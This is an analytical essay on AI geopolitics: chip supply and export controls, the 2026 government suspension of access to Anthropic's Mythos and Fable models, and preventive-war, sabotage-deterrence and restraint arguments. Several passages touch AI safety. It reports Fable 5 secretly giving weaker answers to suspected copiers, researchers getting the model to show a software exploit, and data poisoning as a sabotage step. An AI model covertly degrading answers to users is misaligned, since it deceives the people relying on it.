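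Samsung and Intel also have the chipmaking machines, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan. Each chip takes more than a thousand steps to make, and TSMC has learned through years of mass production how to keep defects rare. It has started production in Arizona, but a new factory takes years and tens of billions of dollars to build. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore hurt nearly every frontier developer at once. AI chips also need very fast memory, which comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

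Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's chips supplied more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and that chips designed by Google and Amazon supplied much of the rest. All three companies have their chips made at TSMC, so competition among designers does little to reduce the dependence on Taiwan.

A developer then has to install the chips in data centres, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend around $650 billion between them in 2026, mostly on such infrastructure. Training one model costs far less than that, but developers also need computing power to run experiments and serve the customers whose payments finance the next model. A medium-sized country could probably afford to train one respectable model, but it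 would have to train another every few months to stay at the frontier.

Researchers are easier to move than factories, although leading companies have offered some of them more than $100 million. The think tank MacroPolo found that American institutions employed 42 per cent of leading AI researchers in 2022, while 47 per cent of leading researchers had earned their first degree in China. The American lead therefore depends partly on foreign researchers, and restricting AI by nationality would weaken that lead.

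### Who has the computing power

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025, and China 15 per cent. Companies owned 80 per cent of the total, up from 40 per cent in 2019. These estimates are rough because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity and Chinese owners disclose little. Google was the largest single owner at the end of 2025, with roughly a quarter of all AI computing power by Epoch AI's estimate.

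A more recent comparison suggests that the gap between the two countries is still wide. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips do less computing with the same power. However, comparing two sites does not measure the countries' total capacity, and Chinese companies also use chips abroad.

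### Export controls and the argument over their effect

In October 2022 the US government began requiring licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The controls were meant to keep the chips from China's armed forces and slow the country's development of advanced AI. A month earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

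To decide which chips need a licence, officials multiply a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

US export rules from 2023 set the main limit at a performance score of 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a score of roughly 15,800. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and it scores about 2,400, within the limit. The H20 is still very useful because it exchanges data with its memory faster than the H100 does, and memory speed matters greatly when a company runs a finished model for customers. Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the stronger H200.

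Smugglers evade export controls by buying chips through front companies in third countries. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with 140,000 as their best guess. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres, because American officials have traditionally not counted remote use as an export. Matthew Ferren, a former Defense Department official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* that Chinese firms were still getting advanced American-designed chips through "poorly guarded loopholes".

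Supporters of the chip export controls can cite Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent, and argued that the controls had encouraged Chinese competitors. Huang had a commercial interest in the matter, but the economic reasoning is sound, because a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers who might otherwise have ignored it. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. It had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

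China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, so the export controls sped up that effort but did not cause it. Both sides may be right about different periods, since Chinese developers are short of chips now but may have a supply that Washington cannot cut off by the 2030s. The controls therefore look better to someone who expects the next few years to be decisive than to someone who expects decades of competition. The case for restricting chipmaking machines is stronger than the case for restricting chips, because a Chinese rival without those machines finds it harder to supply the market that chip restrictions create.

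### Why a large lead in chips buys only months

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a result takes 10^26 operations today, then *t* years later it takes:

10^26 / 6^*t*

The costs below assume that an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

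| Years later | Operations needed | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $0.6 million |

These costs cover only the final training run, not staff, data or failed experiments. The rate of improvement is also uncertain. If efficiency only doubled each year, the same result would still cost about $35 million after two years. Either way, many universities and most governments will soon be able to afford a capability that only a few companies can afford today.

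The leaders benefit from better methods too, so followers don't catch up just because old results get cheaper. Suppose that a leader's computing power and efficiency together improve by a factor of *g* each year, and that a follower has the same methods but only a share *s* of the leader's computing power. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after:

ln(1/*s*) / ln(*g*) years

With a tenth of the computing power, the delay is about eight months if *g* = 30 (fivefold growth in computing and sixfold in efficiency), and about 15 months if only efficiency improves (*g* = 6). This helps explain how China can be so far behind in chips yet fairly close in models.

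Better methods seem to have mattered more than bigger training runs lately. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule based on the 10^26 threshold that Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 would have missed them. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since finding a better method takes many experiments. Rivals can avoid repeating all those experiments by learning the method from published papers or from researchers who change jobs, and they can copy some of a model's skills by distillation.

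Leaders may underestimate how quickly this happens. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Five months later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 at hacking. One release doesn't fulfil a prediction about many companies, but anyone can download this model. Ferren cites estimates that put China's leading models three to eight months behind the American ones.

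A government without a frontier developer can therefore run AI with the capabilities of several months ago on its own computers, but needs a foreign company to give it access to the latest capabilities. This delay hardly matters for translation or tax administration, but it matters a great deal when attackers and defenders are searching the same software for flaws.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos

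In 2026, this dependence led to a diplomatic dispute over who could use Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic's announcements establish most of the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 American launch partners and more than 40 other organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 2 June | Anthropic announces about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries |
| 9 June | A few trusted partners (Mythos 5); the general public (Fable 5, the same model with stronger safeguards) |
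| 12 June | No customers for either new model, after a US government order |
| 26 June | Selected US organisations (Mythos 5) |
| 1 July | The general public again (Fable 5) |
| 10 September | The European Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency has Mythos 5 |

Officials in Washington disagreed about access from the start. The National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April even though its parent, the Defense Department, had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", Axios reported in *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). CISA, which helps protect civilian networks, did not have access, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

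The White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security but also thought Anthropic was short of computing power, The Decoder reported in *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic replied that computing power was "not a constraint", in a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

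The order of 12 June came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5.21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. The order covered all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

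Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security reports that the department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

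Neither ground fits the order well. A rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian lawyer, and Mayer Brown calls its worldwide use unprecedented. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had said the opposite about remote software in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. If the new interpretation is correct, Commerce may already have the authority to stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips abroad, which would affect far more of the industry than one company's models.

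An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the consultation process required by law and whether other models had the same capability (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. Officials can trace a chip by its serial number, but establishing a customer's nationality online is much harder.

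The evidence behind the order is also in dispute. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. If so, Chinese intelligence could get the same help elsewhere despite the order. However, Anthropic was defending its own product. Ferren also mentions a second reported concern, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. An order based on that concern would make more sense, though better checks on users would address it more directly than a ban on foreigners.

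The order also cut off some of the US government's own access. According to a US official cited in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, NSA teams that test the security of American networks lost the access to Mythos they had through Project Glasswing. The agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. Senator Mark Warner had said that Mythos broke into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours, but the official said Warner had misunderstood an authorised test.

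On 30 June the government lifted the controls. In return Anthropic promised officials earlier access to new models, quick warnings about ways round its safeguards, and computing power for government research. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again whenever it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because of government concerns.

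NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that the official agenda barely mentioned access to AI, but European governments were frustrated. Only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to run early tests. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first. Moving first was difficult for allies who were waiting for permission from a company and from Washington. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" and complained that Europe was losing its way in business.

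The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 in September, three months after Anthropic had promised it, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, an EU spokesman said in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

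### How dependence becomes a security problem

The states most exposed to such decisions are middle powers, which have economic or diplomatic weight but do not build frontier AI. The most immediate danger for them is losing time to prepare. Mythos 5's first users had it almost five months before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, apart from the interruption in June. ENISA had it for 55 days. Europe as a whole was better placed than its agency, because the June expansion included organisations in France and Germany, according to The Free Press Journal. But Glasswing had only about 200 members in June, and Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools.

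Dependence can also give a supplier power over its customers. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) describes how a state with authority over a central point in a network can watch what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012 the international payments network SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions, after strong American pressure. A frontier developer is in a similar position, because it can see what its customers ask and close their accounts.

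While the EU was discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic and preparing a technology dialogue with the United States, its spokesman insisted that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". The EU seems to have considered that Washington might demand concessions in exchange for access, though nobody has shown that it did.

Open-weight models weaken such threats. A government that loses a leading American model can switch to an open one that is several months behind, so it should be willing to concede only what those months are worth, which could be a lot during a wave of cyberattacks. The government also needs chips to run an open model, but a ban on chip sales takes effect slowly because chips already in a data centre keep working for years. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, lost Fable 5 within hours.

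Governments can hedge by using several suppliers or building their own systems. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that stands to gain if they do, told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where possible and "build around what we can't". At the G7 summit in June, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly used the ban to warn other leaders about relying on American models. Yet later that month the EU and several European governments, while trying to rely less on American models, deepened their dependence on American-led supply chains by joining Pax Silica, a US effort to secure chips and minerals.

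Some hedges against dependence on American AI are weaker than they look. Tech Policy Press points out that American companies sell much of the AI advertised as "sovereign", including Amazon's "AWS European Sovereign Cloud". Data stored in Germany may be easier to protect, but an American company still runs the service. A Chinese open-weight model keeps working whatever the US government decides, but its users depend on a Chinese company for the next version and may worry about hidden flaws. Ferren warned that allies would not adopt American AI if the US government kept restricting it without notice. Controls meant to keep capabilities from China could therefore lead some of America's allies to become customers of Chinese developers.

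Private companies also make decisions that affect foreign policy. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Anthropic's choice of which organisations could use Mythos to search their software affected which countries were better defended. Fable 5 had also been giving weaker answers to users Anthropic suspected of trying to copy the model, without telling them. The company apologised in June. A ministry that relied on the model could not have known whether it was affected.

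The essay *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) argues that frontier AI gives both companies and governments new ways to exercise power. In the Mythos dispute, outsiders could not easily separate the two. Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access in April, and the White House objected. In June the government barred foreigners whom Anthropic had wanted to serve. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which foreign partners to admit. An ally waiting for access therefore did not know whether to negotiate with the company or with Washington. Its citizens could not vote out either one, a problem Schoemaker stresses in *The Off-Switch Problem*.

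## How a race for the lead could provoke attack, and proposals for deterrence and restraint

A country that loses access to an American model suffers delay and inconvenience, but its government still expects to survive. Some analysts think that a much larger lead in AI could make rival governments fear for their survival and use force to stop the leader. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, which speeds up progress.
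2. The country that reaches this point first pulls away from its rivals, even if its lead was small.
3. The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that the country could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position.
4. Rivals foresee this and launch a preventive attack, striking now because they expect the leader to be much stronger later.

A government could take the fourth step even if the first three were mistaken, because leaders act on what they believe about a technology. Karl Mueller makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.

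### Whether a small lead would grow

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a widely read case for the first two steps in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected companies to run millions of automated researchers, which could compress a decade of progress in algorithms into a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this an "intelligence recursion". If research became ten times as fast, a country that reached that speed six months before its rival would make five years' worth of ordinary progress in those six months.

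A leader's advantage keeps growing only if each advance brings the next one sooner. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability over 12 months, and the next three doublings take 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Its advantage over a follower on the same path six months behind would grow from 1.4-fold to almost fivefold in less than a year. If the easy discoveries ran out and the second doubling took 18 months instead, the advantage would shrink to about 1.3-fold.

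Nobody knows which pattern AI research will follow. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give reasons for doubt. Extra computing power and data may bring smaller and smaller gains, and followers can learn from the leader's models. Automated researchers would also have to wait for their experiments to run, so a shortage of chips could hold back even millions of them.

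Espionage could also shorten a lead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this history that even an AI project with the security of Los Alamos would leak key ideas, and rival teams would stay close behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that, by most accounts, AI companies have reached only the second or third of RAND's five levels of protection, too low to stop a determined state. A thief with enough chips could run a stolen model immediately, but a country with fewer chips than the leader could run fewer automated researchers, so theft might not remove the lead completely.

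### Whether better AI could overpower a nuclear state

Aschenbrenner compared the third step to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's large army with few losses. He estimated that the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. Automated scientists might open a similar gap within a few years. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons as possible results, but expect that no single invention will matter as much as the ability to keep fielding new weapons faster than anyone else.

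Fielding a weapon takes much longer than designing one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armed forces need weapons in large numbers, and robotics has improved more slowly than software. A country may therefore need to be many generations of AI ahead before it can dominate its rivals, which gives them more time to catch up.

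Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AI will not give any country a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or stop the missiles that survive. The defender can deploy decoys, move its launchers at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. The attacker cannot rehearse the whole operation in realistic conditions.

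The arithmetic also favours the defender. If a rival has 300 launchers and an attack has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, three will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 5 per cent (0.99^300). To have a 74 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need 99.9 per cent success against each launcher. This calculation assumes that the launchers fail independently. A hidden flaw in the command network could disable many of them at once, which is why cyberattacks worry nuclear planners more than better targeting alone would. But an attacker who relied on such a flaw would be risking millions of lives on software it had never used in war.

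Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can settle whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, and they compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning about AI far beyond human ability, but it would support almost any prediction. Fearon's argument is stronger for the systems that governments are likely to face in the next few years, because it rests on specific countermeasures. Even so, a state might attack because it wrongly believes its deterrent is about to fail, a danger that Miles Brundage raises in the same collection.

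### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A two-period version of Fearon's bargaining model shows when a preventive attack would make sense. States A and B compete for a prize worth 1 in each period. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes both prizes. A has a 0.3 chance of winning now but will have a 0.9 chance in the second period, and a war costs each side 0.1. B's options are:

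- fight now: 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3
- wait: at most 1 + 0 = 1.0

B attacks because it would be far weaker if it waited. Even if A gave B the whole first prize, B could expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a war in the second period, so A could then take everything.

A would prefer to avoid war by giving B the first prize and 0.3 of the second. B would then get as much as from fighting, and A would get 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. But, as in Fearon's original model, nothing would force A to keep such a promise later.

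If each side loses 0.5 in a war, B gets only 1.4 − 0.5 = 0.9 from fighting. B then prefers to wait if A gives it at least 0.9 of the first prize. The break-even loss is 0.4. The losses from a nuclear war would far exceed the value of almost any ordinary prize, which is the main reason to expect the United States and China to avoid a preventive war. A government that believed its survival was at stake might still accept the risk, because it would value the prize much more highly.

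Doubt about the shift also makes B more patient. Return to a war cost of 0.1, and let *q* be the probability, in B's view, that A really will become dominant. Otherwise A's chance of winning stays at 0.3, and B can count on at least 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 in the second period. B attacks only if:

1.3 > 1 + 0.6 × (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 0.5

In this example, B has to think that A is more likely than not to become dominant. A warning that a rival *might* gain a decisive strategic advantage would not be enough.

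The model leaves out much of what a government would consider. B could steal A's models, speed up its own research or look for allies. It might also sabotage a data centre without starting a war, which would be cheaper but less certain to work. An attack might only delay A, and A might hide its best systems or retaliate. When Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq responded by expanding its secret nuclear weapons programme.

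Rendall and colleagues give further reasons to doubt that a state would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. A government going to war with a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless is also hard to imagine. But the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in power during the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly. They add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

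### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In a joint paper, Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) expect states to act against a dangerous AI project well before they consider war. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which a state that suffers a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return. Under MAIM, a state instead disrupts a rival's project before the project can produce a decisive advantage or an AI that nobody controls. Each government knows its rivals can do this, so it has less reason to try for dominance.

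The sabotage could escalate in five steps:

1. Spies learn what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work, for example by corrupting training data so that the finished model performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks shut down cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centres.
5. The attacker threatens other targets that have nothing to do with AI.

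Hendrycks and colleagues use this logic to argue against a secret American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Such a programme would need enormous data centres that satellites could see, and its supporters assume that China would let it finish. To keep sabotage from turning into war, states would agree on what each step means, allow some inspection and build data centres away from cities. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists the last of these measures.

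MAIM works only if rivals can see a dangerous project. Data centres are easy to find today because of their size and heat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that better algorithms and training spread over several sites will eventually make large centres unnecessary. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a project that needs 1,000 megawatts now would need about 28 megawatts in two years, and a country could hide a site of that size among thousands of ordinary ones. More states could then cross any fixed capability threshold in secret, although a project at the frontier would still be hard to hide because it will probably use as many chips as its developers can get.

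States also need to know what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues propose fully autonomous AI research as the red line. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected that such research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. For example, no country has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said precisely which attacks would bring a nuclear response.

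A vague threat can work when everyone can recognise the forbidden act, such as disabling a power grid. The automation of AI research is harder to recognise, because AI already does part of the work and its share may grow to nearly all of it without any visible event. An outsider would need access to a company's internal records to tell whether humans were supervising the research.

Even reliable sabotage may not deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argued that the threat of sabotage gives a government little reason to stop its programme voluntarily, because it would lose the programme either way. A simple calculation supports them. If a project costs $100 billion and global dominance would be worth $10 trillion to a government, even a 10 per cent chance of escaping sabotage gives the attempt an expected value of $1 trillion. The attempt stops being worthwhile only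 if sabotage works more than 99 per cent of the time, or if the attacker adds a further punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM could help even if it doesn't prevent every attempt. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money and time on protection, which slows its research. If it refuses all talks and keeps going, its rivals learn how serious it is. This is a reasonable defence, but it changes the proposal from deterring a race to slowing one down. The slowdown could also push states towards more violent methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could make projects too secure for spies and hackers to disrupt, leaving missiles as the only threat. Even ordinary measures to stop criminals from stealing a model's weights make it harder for another government to sabotage the project.

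Critics also warn of attacks based on bad intelligence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubted that victims could identify their attackers. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage stops a project whoever carries it out. That is true of the immediate damage, but the victim may retaliate against the wrong country. A government that expected sabotage would also be quicker to mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

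Hendrycks and Khoja say that these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that intelligence agencies already spy on one another's AI projects and prepare attacks on networks. But a public doctrine that treats sabotage as legitimate could also make attacks more frequent. They also compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Their best argument is that governments may accept inspections only if they think their rivals could otherwise stop their projects by force. If so, MAIM is most useful as temporary pressure for an agreement, which is also how its supporters describe it.

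### Promising not to dominate

A leader could also try to make its rivals less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival, even if it became able to. The aim is to benefit the United States by avoiding a war. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to preserve stability instead of maximising its chance of winning.

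Such a promise is hard to believe for two reasons. A penalty that restrains the United States today may do little to restrain it once AI has made it far richer and stronger. And a president who sincerely wants peace may later change course, or lose office to someone more aggressive. A rival therefore has to judge how future American leaders would behave in a position that no government has ever held.

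States usually make promises believable through costly signals, which are actions that an insincere government would be less willing to take. Patell and Guest examine four kinds:

| Signal | When the state pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands, such as a public pledge | Only if it breaks its word | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk cost, such as money spent now | Immediately, whatever it does later | An aggressive state would pay too |
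| Instalment cost, such as a continuing expense | Later, whatever it does | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost, such as a refundable deposit | Immediately, with a refund if it keeps its word | The deposit may be too small |

Here, a rival cannot tell from a sunk cost whether the United States government is peaceful or aggressive, even though sunk costs usually separate the sincere from the insincere. If a preventive war would cost the United States 50, a peaceful government would pay 20 to avoid it. An aggressive government would pay 20 even more readily, because it would avoid the same war and also gain, say, 100 from dominating its rivals later.

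Tying hands, which means making a promise that carries a penalty if broken, can work if the penalty is large enough. If domination is worth *V* to an aggressive government and it loses *m* by breaking its promise, it keeps the promise only when *m* ≥ *V*. If *V* = 100, a loss of reputation worth 10 would not deter it. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

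The alternative is a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes domination difficult or impossible. The United States could build AI without the most threatening abilities, or train it to refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But developers still cannot make models refuse reliably, and a rival would have to confirm that no secret models lacked these limits. Ordinary scientific AI might also invent a weapon that works without AI, or help build a successor without restrictions. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes special hardware that could enforce some limits, but Patell and Guest note that it may take several years to develop.

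Some modest steps are possible sooner. Companies could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could require its own approval for a first strike, including one that uses only software. American law requires presidents to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days, but several administrations have argued that some operations, such as the 2011 air strikes in Libya, did not count as hostilities. A first strike with AI-designed weapons might be over in hours and involve no soldiers, so a new law would have to cover such cases explicitly. The Pentagon could also give Congress fuller reports on secret AI weapons, though this might alarm rivals by revealing that the weapons were coming.

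Patell and Guest also describe three much more speculative mechanisms. In the first, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival. In the second, the United States would build weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Either side might try to fool the weapons' sensors, so a simpler restriction, such as making a missile shut down when it enters another country's airspace, might be more dependable. In the third, important American systems would lock automatically after a first strike.

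The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment. If a party triggered the procedure, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. When Britain, France and Germany did so in 2025, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. States can therefore still dispute whether someone had the right to trigger an automatic penalty.

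Restraint looks more promising if rivals are uncertain. To fear the worst, a rival must believe that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one and that the United States would use it against them. If the rival puts each of these at 80 per cent, assuming the previous ones hold, the overall probability is 51 per cent, just enough for an attack in the two-period example. Lowering only the last estimate to 60 per cent reduces the overall probability to 38 per cent. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent a war even if the rival still thought the United States would probably use such an advantage against it.

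American rhetoric currently makes a promise of restraint harder to believe, although a foreign government may discount it as campaign talk. Rendall and colleagues quote the Trump administration's aim of "global AI dominance" and the president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Washington also cannot easily reassure rivals by pointing out that private companies build the models. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

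### The case for racing

Deterrence and restraint both require a leading country to accept limits on its advantage. Supporters of racing think this would be a dangerous mistake if it might let an authoritarian rival get ahead. They argue that superintelligence could let a dictatorship control its own people permanently and dominate everyone else, so a democracy should take considerable risks to prevent that.

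Aschenbrenner also argued that a lead would help safety. A country with a comfortable lead can use some of it for careful testing and alignment work at the most dangerous moment, whereas a country whose rival is a month behind may not dare to pause. The leading country can also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Racing may also help safety research directly, because researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying it and can use the new systems as assistants. Earlier progress would also bring cures and economic growth sooner.

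Sarah Kreps offers a different argument for speed in her collection with Brundage and others. She thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which governments cannot tell what their rivals have built. A faster and more open race could shorten that period and give governments a common understanding of the technology. But her argument depends heavily on openness, and states that fear losing a race have strong reasons to keep secrets. A quick race would also leave less time to correct a mistaken estimate.

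Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice between racing and holding back in a table of payoffs. The numbers show how a government ranks the outcomes, not how much each is worth:

| Choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, as supporters see it | 4 | 2 |
| Race, after allowing for its dangers and doubtful rewards | 3 | 1 |

On the figures used by supporters of racing, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign lower values to a mutual race, because it raises the risk of disaster, and to racing alone, because the leader may never gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that with these values racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

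Their revised figures support holding back less strongly than that conclusion suggests. Under those figures, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is still better if the rival races. A cautious government would therefore race unless cooperation brought extra benefits, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue it would. If joint safety research and other cooperation raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be the better choice for any government that thought its rival more likely than not to hold back too.

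### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

In October 2026, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, writing again with Rendall, identified three dangers of racing. One is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win, and a policy of racing could persuade China to commit far more money and people to a contest it had not yet joined. America's lead in chips makes defeat less likely, but if a few months really could be decisive, a stolen model or an unexpected discovery could put China ahead.

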